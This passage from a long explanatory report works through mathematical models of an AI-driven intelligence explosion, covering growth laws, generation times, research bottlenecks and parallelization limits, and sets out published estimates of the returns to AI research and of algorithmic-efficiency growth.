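| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | Infinite at year 20 |
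| 1.5 | 4 | – | Infinite at year 4 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. At p = 0.5 that is 41 percent longer, so growth continues but at a falling percentage rate. At p = 1.1 it is 7 percent shorter. For any p above 1 in this model, doublings shorten by a fixed fraction, which leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense, with the curve climbing toward a vertical line on the graph.

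Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real-world quantity to reach infinity. But a curve with a singularity could still describe AI progress well for a while, perhaps across a very large range of capability.

### Where the exponent comes from

The usual starting point is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or spend time coordinating. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only 52 percent more progress. The exponent β, which is positive, allows for ideas getting harder to find. The exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than an exponential if the number of researchers stays fixed. Jones explained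 the steady exponential growth of real economies by the growing number of people doing research.

AI can supply that growth in researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A measure how efficiently it uses computing power. With a fixed stock of compute C, twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

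This is the simple growth law again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but the remaining ideas are harder, which divides that rate by 2^β.

Much of the literature states the same condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research, or the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The ratio is popular because researchers can estimate it from history. Cunningham and colleagues show that when algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency had quadrupled every year while effort doubled, r would be 2.

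Readers of this literature need to check what r stands for, because Ord uses the letter for the exponent p rather than the ratio. The two are related by p = 1 + β(r − 1), so they pass 1 together but otherwise differ. The ratio shows whether progress would accelerate, but not how sharply. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1, so each doubling is about 7 percent shorter than the last. With λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1, r is still 1.2 but p is only 1.02, so each doubling is about 1.4 percent shorter.

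### A loop through cheaper hardware

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on machine inference, described a similar loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), decades before the recent economic models. The price of computing was then halving about every four years, and he assumed that the pace of this progress was proportional to the number of computer scientists. If artificial computer scientists came to add as much capacity as the human ones, the price would halve every two years instead. The same money would then buy more artificial computer scientists.

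His model has two equations. Let c be the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, with both starting at 1. If R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c

The constant 0.1733 makes x double every four years as long as c stays at 1, but any spending eventually sends c to infinity. If a year's budget could buy the equivalent of the entire human community at the starting price, c reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

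Solomonoff thought the 11-year case was realistic. It assumes spending of ten million dollars a year once a hundred million dollars can buy ten thousand machines, each with the power of a human brain. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

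In Jones's notation, Solomonoff set λ to 1 and β to 0, assuming that researchers never get in each other's way and that ideas never get harder to find. The history of Moore's law contradicts this, since Thorstad's figures show that chip research has become less productive.

Ord condenses the idea into a series that Yudkowsky also used, in which AI researchers keep doubling their own speed and the doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. After ten doublings they are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, less than a day and a half of the four years remains, and they have to complete the next doubling in 17 hours. After twenty doublings they have about one minute to design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips.

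The series can have a finite sum even if speeds eventually grow more slowly than by doubling each generation. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that it is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first. The generations then take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. All of these versions require the time per generation to become arbitrarily short.

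### Growth that beats every exponential but stays finite

Under the simple law dA/dt = kA^p, any growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. If A rises at a rate f(A), then climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

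There is a singularity only if this sum is finite. For kA^p, it is finite when p is above 1. Growth under dA/dt = kA log A is also faster than exponential, because the growth rate keeps rising, but it doesn't produce a singularity. A squares itself at regular intervals, taking as long to go from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. Infinitely many squarings would take infinitely long, so A is finite on every date. This growth is called double exponential because the exponent also grows exponentially.

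Kurzweil preferred this equation. He thought a mathematical singularity unlikely, because he could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He believed double-exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data. He also offered a reason for the formula, which Ord reached independently. If there are A AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers benefit a little from one another's work, total progress is proportional to A log A.

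Ord concedes that double-exponential growth would take some luck. A little duplication of effort or a slight shortage of new ideas would push growth back below exponential, while a power of A even slightly above 1 would produce a singularity. If differential equations were the right tool, double-exponential growth would be an unlikely special case.

### Why generation time matters

Differential equations assume that every improvement feeds back immediately, but an AI system can't help build its successor until the system itself exists. Ord compares this delay to the one in audio feedback, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 meters apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI development, the steps can last months or years.

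Growth in discrete steps behaves differently from continuous growth. Under the rule dA/dt = A², starting at 1, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If A² is instead added at the end of rounds that last one unit each, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is still much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite after any number of rounds because each round adds a finite amount. The same holds for any other rule, however steep.

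To get a singularity, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time. Ord states this as a theorem. Let T be the generation time of each round and ΔA the improvement it brings. There is a singularity if, and only if, two things are true:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up without limit.

A singularity occurs only if rounds of self-improvement raise the AI's ability, A, without limit in a finite total time. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on to A, because the sum of those improvements still grows without limit.

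These two examples also show that the size and speed of the early rounds are more important to worry about than a singularity, because they determine what happens over any period that people care about. In the example without a singularity, A starts at 1 and has more than 600 digits after about two years. In the example with one, A has less than quadrupled after two years, and the singularity is about a century away.

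Generation time also differs from doubling time. If every round takes six months but brings a larger improvement than the last, the doubling time can fall toward zero while the generation time stays at six months. Growth is then faster than exponential, but it has no singularity. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the pattern continues, with one round a month, the measure rises about 310-fold in the first year (1.1 × 1.2 × … × 2.2) and is finite in every month after that, although someone who knew only the simple growth law would conclude that a singularity was coming. With continuous compounding, the curve is e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is steeper but also always finite.

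A different model leads to a similar speed limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. Suppose an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research by 2 percent, but half of this gain is lost in testing and integration, leaving 1 percent. If the same improvement also makes further progress 0.8 percent harder, the reproduction number is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Because this is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, but by at most a factor of 1.25, however much money or compute goes into the research. That limit is about 1.6-fold a year with six-month cycles and 2.4-fold with three-month cycles.

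### How an explosion would end

Generation times seem very unlikely to shrink to zero. They vary widely between kinds of feedback loop. A successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades to develop, while better pretraining takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools, in seconds. But the quickest loops change only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold without changing the underlying model will probably soon run out of useful changes.

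If generation time has a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to go through phases. At first people do the research, and progress is roughly exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

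Suppose, for illustration, that every round multiplies A by 1.5, that the first round takes six months, and that each round is 10 percent shorter than the one before. If rounds could keep shortening forever, infinitely many would fit into five years. If no round can take less than a month, they stop shortening after a little over four years. By then A is growing about 130-fold a year, up from about 2-fold at the start, and it keeps growing at that rate until it nears its ceiling. This would still be called an explosion, even though it never reaches a singularity.

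The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself. Even the best possible algorithm for a neural network might be far worse than some other kind of system, and training data may be missing for skills that people rarely write down. An explosion could also stall because of a limitation in the AI that started it. People forecasting what AI will be able to do after an explosion often overlook these limits and assume that the process runs until it produces something close to a perfect reasoner. In Burtsev's model, the explosion ends gradually, as progress becomes harder near the limits of the current approach and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A new scientific idea could then raise the limit and start the process again.

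### Infinities that come from the measure

Some singularities appear only because of how a quantity is measured. Suppose an AI system has a 10 percent chance of making a mistake in each hour of work, and that this falls by one percentage point a month. The average time between mistakes starts at 10 hours, then rises to 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine, and infinity after ten, when the system has stopped making mistakes of that kind. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, one that disappears under a different system of measurement. The best-known example is at the edge of a black hole, where the original equations gave an infinity that physicists took decades to trace to the choice of coordinates. Ulam used the phrase "essential singularity", but physicists use it for the contrasting case, a singularity that no change of coordinates can remove.

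Time horizons, a popular measure of AI progress, are based on the length of the tasks a system can complete. Ord thinks they work somewhat like the time between mistakes. A system with an infinite time horizon would perform the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability, but it could still be bad at learning from few examples or at creative work if the test does not include them. Algorithmic efficiency could raise a similar problem. Recent training methods depend heavily on automatic checking, so even unlimited compute might not produce a system that is good at tasks whose answers a computer cannot check.

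Switching to a logarithmic scale cannot create or remove a singularity. If a quantity A goes to infinity on some date, so does log A. But the switch can turn growth that is faster than exponential into growth that isn't, so calling progress "faster than exponential" means little without a stated scale.

### Steps that AI cannot speed up

The equation L = CA assumes that AI does every part of the research. If some part still needs people, it can limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a project needs all of its tasks in fixed proportions and AI can do 90 percent of them at almost no cost. The human researchers can then all move to the remaining 10 percent. That part gets ten times as much human effort as before, so the project can run at up to ten times its original speed. Improving the AI's work on the other 90 percent can't raise this limit. If AI learns to do 99 percent of the tasks, the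 limit rises to a hundred times the original speed.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds a full model on this idea. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. The standard model merges the two, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies, for example, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

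Neither kind of progress is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that need people come to dominate, as in the example above. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of compute has to cover more and more tasks. A company that employs 1,000 researchers and has enough compute to do the work of 1,000 more can never get more than the equivalent of 2,000 researchers, however many tasks its AI has learned.

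In the model, a 1 percent advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ percent. A software-driven explosion then needs both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When η is 1, the efficiency condition is the same as the earlier one, that λ must exceed β. The other condition has a surprising consequence. In this model AI never automates research completely, because some human tasks always remain, yet an explosion is still possible if their share shrinks fast enough. Many earlier arguments treated full automation as the threshold. Tadepalli replaces it with a speed, which is easier to observe before the fact.

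The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so it can't show whether the need for that compute would stop an explosion. It also counts better work on a task as a gain in efficiency, so in the model, enough non-experts can still replace an expert within a single task.

Another possible bottleneck is the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. In Jones's equation, enough researchers can produce progress at any speed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. The engineers would have to find, make and test possible improvements, usually several times over, and some of these steps have to wait for others.

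Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the model, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. If a company can run a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 50,000, it gets the progress of 50,000. An explosion then depends on how fast that limit rises. If the limit keeps pace with the growth in researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, an explosion happens later and more slowly. If it rises more slowly still, automation may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating.

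AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share all their notes and code. Trammell therefore expects the limit on useful team size to jump when AI takes over research, by a large amount, but that doesn't mean the limit will keep rising. Nobody has measured how fast it rises. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem to find the size at which extra agents stop helping.

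Bottlenecks also explain how progress could accelerate for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Improving that process helps at first, but once it accounts for only about 1 percent of the total compute cost, improving it further achieves almost nothing. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the speed of those calculations.

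Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to help much more with some parts of model building than others. The biggest gains should come where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, with smaller gains where they are hard to check, such as designing a new kind of network. During a spurt, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration can hold for months and then fail, even if it is measured correctly.

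### Loops that reinforce each other

Other parts of the economy can also strengthen the feedback. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which progress in each kind of research raises the productivity of the others. For example, better software helps people design chips, and better chips help them develop software. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive when these loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

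Two feedback loops can accelerate growth together even if neither could alone. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.8 percent, and the same is true of chips. Because 0.8 is below 1, each field's percentage growth rate would fall if it improved alone. Now suppose that a 1 percent improvement in either field also raises the rate of progress in the other by 0.3 percent. When both improve by 1 percent, the rate of progress in each rises by 1.1 percent, so their percentage growth rates increase. With more fields or effects of unequal strength, growth accelerates in this way if the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of effects is above 1.

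Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation with values based on recent trends in AI. Fully automating software research, along with only 5 percent of the research in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not prevent this if AI took over new tasks fast enough. The model treats feedback as continuous, but Ord's result implies that some minimum generation time would change the course of events by the time the model reaches its singularity. New chip factories and power plants are also among the slowest parts of any such feedback loop.

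The loop through money can also operate inside a single company, where better models bring in revenue that buys chips and data for the next models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is already happening. AI progress could therefore accelerate even if better software alone were not enough, though that acceleration would not be a software-driven explosion.

Burtsev applies the same mathematics to AI companies that learn from one another. The industry as a whole can have a reproduction number above 1 even if every company's is below 1, because an improvement at one company helps its rivals and some of the benefit later returns to it. This makes precise the reply to Hanson that an explosion doesn't have to take place inside one organization. Someone studying a single company could therefore miss it.

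### Better at AI research, but at what else?

The feedback loop only requires AI to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability, and contrast it with the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might surpass people at optimizing algorithms, where a computer can score every attempt, but remain worse than people at work with little training data and no clear score. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate without a matching acceleration in fields such as medicine or in economic output.

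In these equations, algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while progress in broad capabilities slows. Suppose the combined strength of the loops is 1.2, so that efficiency accelerates, but each 1 percent gain in efficiency reduces the effect of further efficiency on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the first figure minus the second is above 1, and here it is 0.9. AI would get better at AI research faster and faster, while its progress at everything else slowed down.

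The line between narrow and broad is less sharp in practice, as Cunningham and colleagues admit. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work that computers can check, including much of programming and mathematics, and some of the gains might eventually spread further. But most of these equations describe algorithmic efficiency, and an explosion in efficiency could produce a much smaller change in what AI can do for people or to them.

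### What the models leave to measurement

In these models, whether an intelligence explosion occurs depends on the returns to research, the generation time, and the share of the work that AI can't do. The models don't determine the values of these quantities, which have to come from data on real AI research. Most of that data is from years when people did nearly all of the work.

Even good data might not settle the question, because whether a process has a singularity depends on the whole future course of the feedback. Returns above 1 over the past few years are some evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 are some evidence against, but returns could change later. Ord recommends also watching whether returns are rising or falling, and asking AI companies to report their generation times.

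The borderline cases are especially hard to tell apart. In the table at the start of this section, p = 1 and p = 1.1 give values of 2.72 and 2.87 after two years, a difference of less than 6 percent, which is too small for any existing measure of AI capability to detect. By year 20, the first has reached about 22,000 and the second is infinite. The speed of progress is also a poor guide. Burtsev shows that extra money and staff can make progress fast even when the reproduction number is below 1, and that when the number first rises above 1, the acceleration may be too slight to notice.

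## Estimates of the feedback from past AI progress

Researchers estimate the returns to research, r, by comparing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency with that of research effort. Both rates are hard to measure.

The usual starting point is that ideas get harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) for computer hardware, agriculture, drug development and other fields, where keeping up the same rate of progress took much more research than before. The eighteenfold fall in chip research productivity that Thorstad cites is one of their results.

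Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips rose about eighteenfold, which is 4.2 doublings. Transistor counts doubled every two years, or about 21 times in that period. That is about five doublings per doubling of research effort, so r for chips was about 5. Chip progress didn't explode despite this high r, because an explosion also requires the technology to do its own research, and better chips did not take over the work of chip researchers.

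The figure of 5 is also too high for AI software. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and his co-authors measured research in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. A software-driven explosion would add researchers without adding hardware, so the relevant r is lower.

### Estimates for AI software

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. As a stand-in for research effort, they counted each year's published papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. For the other term in the ratio, they used existing estimates of how fast efficiency had grown in each area.

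Those estimates give only one average growth rate per area, not a value for each year. Ho and Whitfill therefore used a Bayesian method, which combines limited data with explicit starting assumptions. Tadepalli compares two of their results with earlier estimates, including one by Davidson and Houlden (2025) for computer vision and one by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) for computer chess.

| Area | Estimate by | Central r | Range |
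|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

All three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are above 1, the level at which fully automated research would accelerate. But their 90 percent intervals for vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) extend well below 1. Chess has the lowest central estimate and the best data on output, since the ratings of chess programs form a continuous record. The chess estimate is only weak evidence about language models, which people build very differently.

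Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, which uses OpenAI's spending and staff instead of papers. Between 2022 and 2025, its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. In logarithms, the usual way to compare growth rates, these are 1.3 and 0.85. Compute made up roughly two-thirds of research spending, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight. Efficiency grew about threefold a year, or 1.1 in logarithms:

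r ≈ 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is just below 1, and the true value could easily be on either side. The two-thirds figure is partly a guess. OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute gives a compute share of 59 percent. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader range of research, raises the compute share to about 75 percent.

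This method also shows how an explosion on fixed hardware could fail. If compute contributes two-thirds of research effort, adding AI researchers increases only the remaining third. Under the simplest assumption about how the two combine, r falls to a third of its former value, so the estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and the others drop further.

### From the returns to a tenfold speed-up

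Chan and colleagues use the estimates based on papers to project what would happen if AI did all the research. Their averages across the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in Jones's equation, where λ measures how much extra researchers add to progress and β measures how much harder ideas get to find.

With full automation, every doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. A tenfold rise in the pace takes log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues assume 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate for training efficiency, and round up to nine doublings:

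4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. Efficiency would have risen about 500-fold, compared with 14-fold if the pace had stayed constant.

The projection assumes that r stays at this level and that no other bottleneck appears. The second assumption is hard to defend for the whole 17 months, because a large training run can take three months or more, while the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. The equation also reaches infinity after about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold speed-up, so it is probably already close to breaking down at month 17.

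In Jones's model, λ should be at most 1, but the estimate is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by a factor of 2.6. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, though they hope that their ratio is more reliable.

But the length of the speed-up depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, β is 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.6, it takes about three years. If the ratio is below 1, progress doesn't accelerate. With r at 0.73, the bottom of the range for computer vision, and β unchanged, each doubling would take about 21 percent longer than the last. The 17-month projection is best read as an example of how fast progress could be if the returns are favorable.

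### The feedback while people still do much of the work

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. One point is a small step; Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

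returns to research × proportional gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

A unit of efficiency here means growth by a factor of about 2.7, the base of natural logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at 1 and the third quantity at 6.5, so the gain in research effort per ECI point has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If each point adds about 15 percent to research effort, those 4.5 points roughly double it. With r equal to 1, research effort must double for the next doubling of efficiency to come as quickly as the last, and progress accelerates if effort more than doubles.

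To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside the coding agent Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift in a company survey. Spread evenly over 16 points, this gives

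4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, the uplift would have had to be roughly tenfold. By this measure, the feedback in the first half of 2026 was a little over half as strong as it needed to be.

Most of these numbers are guesses or close to it:

- **The returns of 1** come from dividing a threefold yearly gain in efficiency by a threefold yearly growth in research effort. The efficiency figure comes from data that end in 2023. The effort figure covers staff and experimental compute but leaves out the inference compute that runs AI researchers, because no company publishes its spending on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this would raise the growth in effort and lower r.
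- **The 6.5** comes from how ECI scores rise with training compute. It assumes that better algorithms raise capability in exactly the same way as more compute does.
- **The fourfold uplift** is what staff said about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run to a different model. It also describes the work of people, which is only part of research effort. If labor is a third of the total, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, a fourfold uplift raises research effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point.

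The average could also hide a recent increase. If almost all of the uplift came with the last eight of the 16 points, the gain from those eight was about 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They suggest testing this more directly by checking whether Anthropic's research became 15 percent more productive when it switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which only the company could determine.

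The study that projects a tenfold speed-up and the one that finds the feedback too weak assume different degrees of automation. Chan and colleagues describe a future in which AI does all of the research, so doubling efficiency doubles research effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, at 9 percent per point, doubling efficiency raises effort by only 48 percent, because people and hardware still account for much of it. Even with the higher returns that Chan and colleagues use, about 1.39, that increase would be too small for acceleration to sustain itself. Both results can be right if AI later takes over much more of the work.

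The studies' estimates of r differ, and the difference matters more as automation increases. With full automation, progress accelerates if r is 1.39 but continues at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1.

### How much of the progress came from scale

The biggest doubt about all estimates of r concerns what they count as progress in algorithms. Researchers rarely observe this progress directly, so they measure how much capability has improved, subtract what they think extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to better software. But compute grew while software improved, so some gains that appear to come from software may have depended on more compute. If so, an r estimated from past data would be too high for a future in which the amount of hardware stays fixed.

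Earlier work had estimated that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the period's main innovations to measure how much each one contributed. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

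Their explanation is that some innovations help much more in large models. They trained an LSTM, a type of network common before 2017, and a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, to predict text. With a training budget of 10^15 arithmetic operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With 30 times that budget, it was 26 times as efficient. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 operations, close to the largest budgets they considered, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

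Nearly all of this gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the research group behind the paper, concludes that much of what looks like steady discovery may have come from scaling up compute.

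The difference is very large for an explosion on fixed hardware. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 6,930-fold over the eleven years, or about 2.2-fold a year. Changes that depend on scale contributed 2,700-fold, and the remaining improvements contributed only 2.6-fold, or 9 percent a year. If research effort grew about 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates for more recent years, the full gain gives an r of about 0.9, and the part that does not depend on scale gives an r of about 0.1.

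An r of 0.1 is probably too low. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so applying their results to the largest models requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. They did not test improvements in post-training, and the estimate for better data came from other studies. Also, if compute were held fixed at today's level, companies could keep using the large computers they have already built. They would keep their existing gains from scale, though their further gains would be limited.

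Cunningham and colleagues raise another possibility, that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. A company whose compute had stopped growing would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that use it better, and AI researchers might find many of them. Nobody knows how many exist, because few companies have needed to look until now.

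### Whether research needs more compute for experiments

Fixed hardware could also slow research by limiting the number of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model, with the rest going to final training runs.

The value of extra AI labor when experimental compute is scarce depends on how easily labor can replace compute. Extra labor would help a great deal if careful researchers could choose better experiments and learn more from each, but very little if they quickly ran out of hardware to test their ideas on.

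In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how readily labor can replace compute in AI research. They looked at how AI companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as the relative price of the two changed. The result depended on an assumption they could not test with their data. They found that labor could readily replace compute if useful experiments could stay small, but that the two were strong complements if experiments had to grow with the largest training runs, so a shortage of compute would hold research back.

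More efficient algorithms would not necessarily solve the problem in the second case. Suppose a company can run ten large tests at a time, each using a tenth of its computers. If better algorithms make training twice as efficient, the company will want to use the gain to build a more capable model. The tests will have to be scaled up to match that model, so each will still use a tenth of the computers, and the company will still be able to run only ten at a time.

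People who train models have reported that whether an idea works can depend on scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an article by Anson Ho, quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, training a model to reason step by step would probably have achieved little with GPT-2 but became very important for later models.

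However, researchers have long used small experiments to predict how larger models will behave. AI could develop better prediction methods, which would reduce the need for large tests. It is therefore uncertain whether compute would be a bottleneck, but the possibility is a strong reason not to treat an r above 1 as enough for an explosion.

### What the estimates count as effort

Research papers are also an imperfect measure of research effort. A paper by one student counts the same as a paper by a hundred engineers, and companies publish less of their best work than universities do. Ho and Whitfill write that they counted papers, while Chan and colleagues describe the same measure as the number of unique authors. Neither count measures the hours or skill that went into the work.

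Ideas also move between research areas. Transformers use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to earlier work in computer vision. A count of language papers misses that effort, but a count of all AI papers includes much work that never helped language models. The effect on r depends on whether the missing effort grew faster or slower than the counted effort. Ho and Whitfill think academic research grew more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r.

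Most estimates also leave out progress in post-training and in the software that gives models tools and instructions, and including it could raise the estimated r. They treat better AI as equivalent to more AI, which may understate r if the quality of researchers matters more than their number.

Another limitation is that existing estimates of r use training efficiency, or how little compute developers need to build a model of a given ability, while the size of an AI workforce depends on inference efficiency, or how little compute a finished model needs to run. Both have improved quickly, but nobody knows whether they respond to research effort in the same way.

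Jones designed his equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research effort could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and the equation may not hold under those conditions even if the estimate of r is correct.

### How fast efficiency is improving

These calculations all depend on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and estimates of that rate vary widely. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The paper also found that growth in compute contributed more to progress over the decade than better algorithms did.

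More recent estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, found a sixfold gain a year with its main method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a gain of between 16 and 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. *The Price of Progress* (Hans Gundlach and others, 2025) studied the falling price of running open models and attributed about a threefold gain a year to algorithms after allowing for cheaper hardware. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year for training as a whole.

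| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at large scale, 2012–2023 | 2.2× | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
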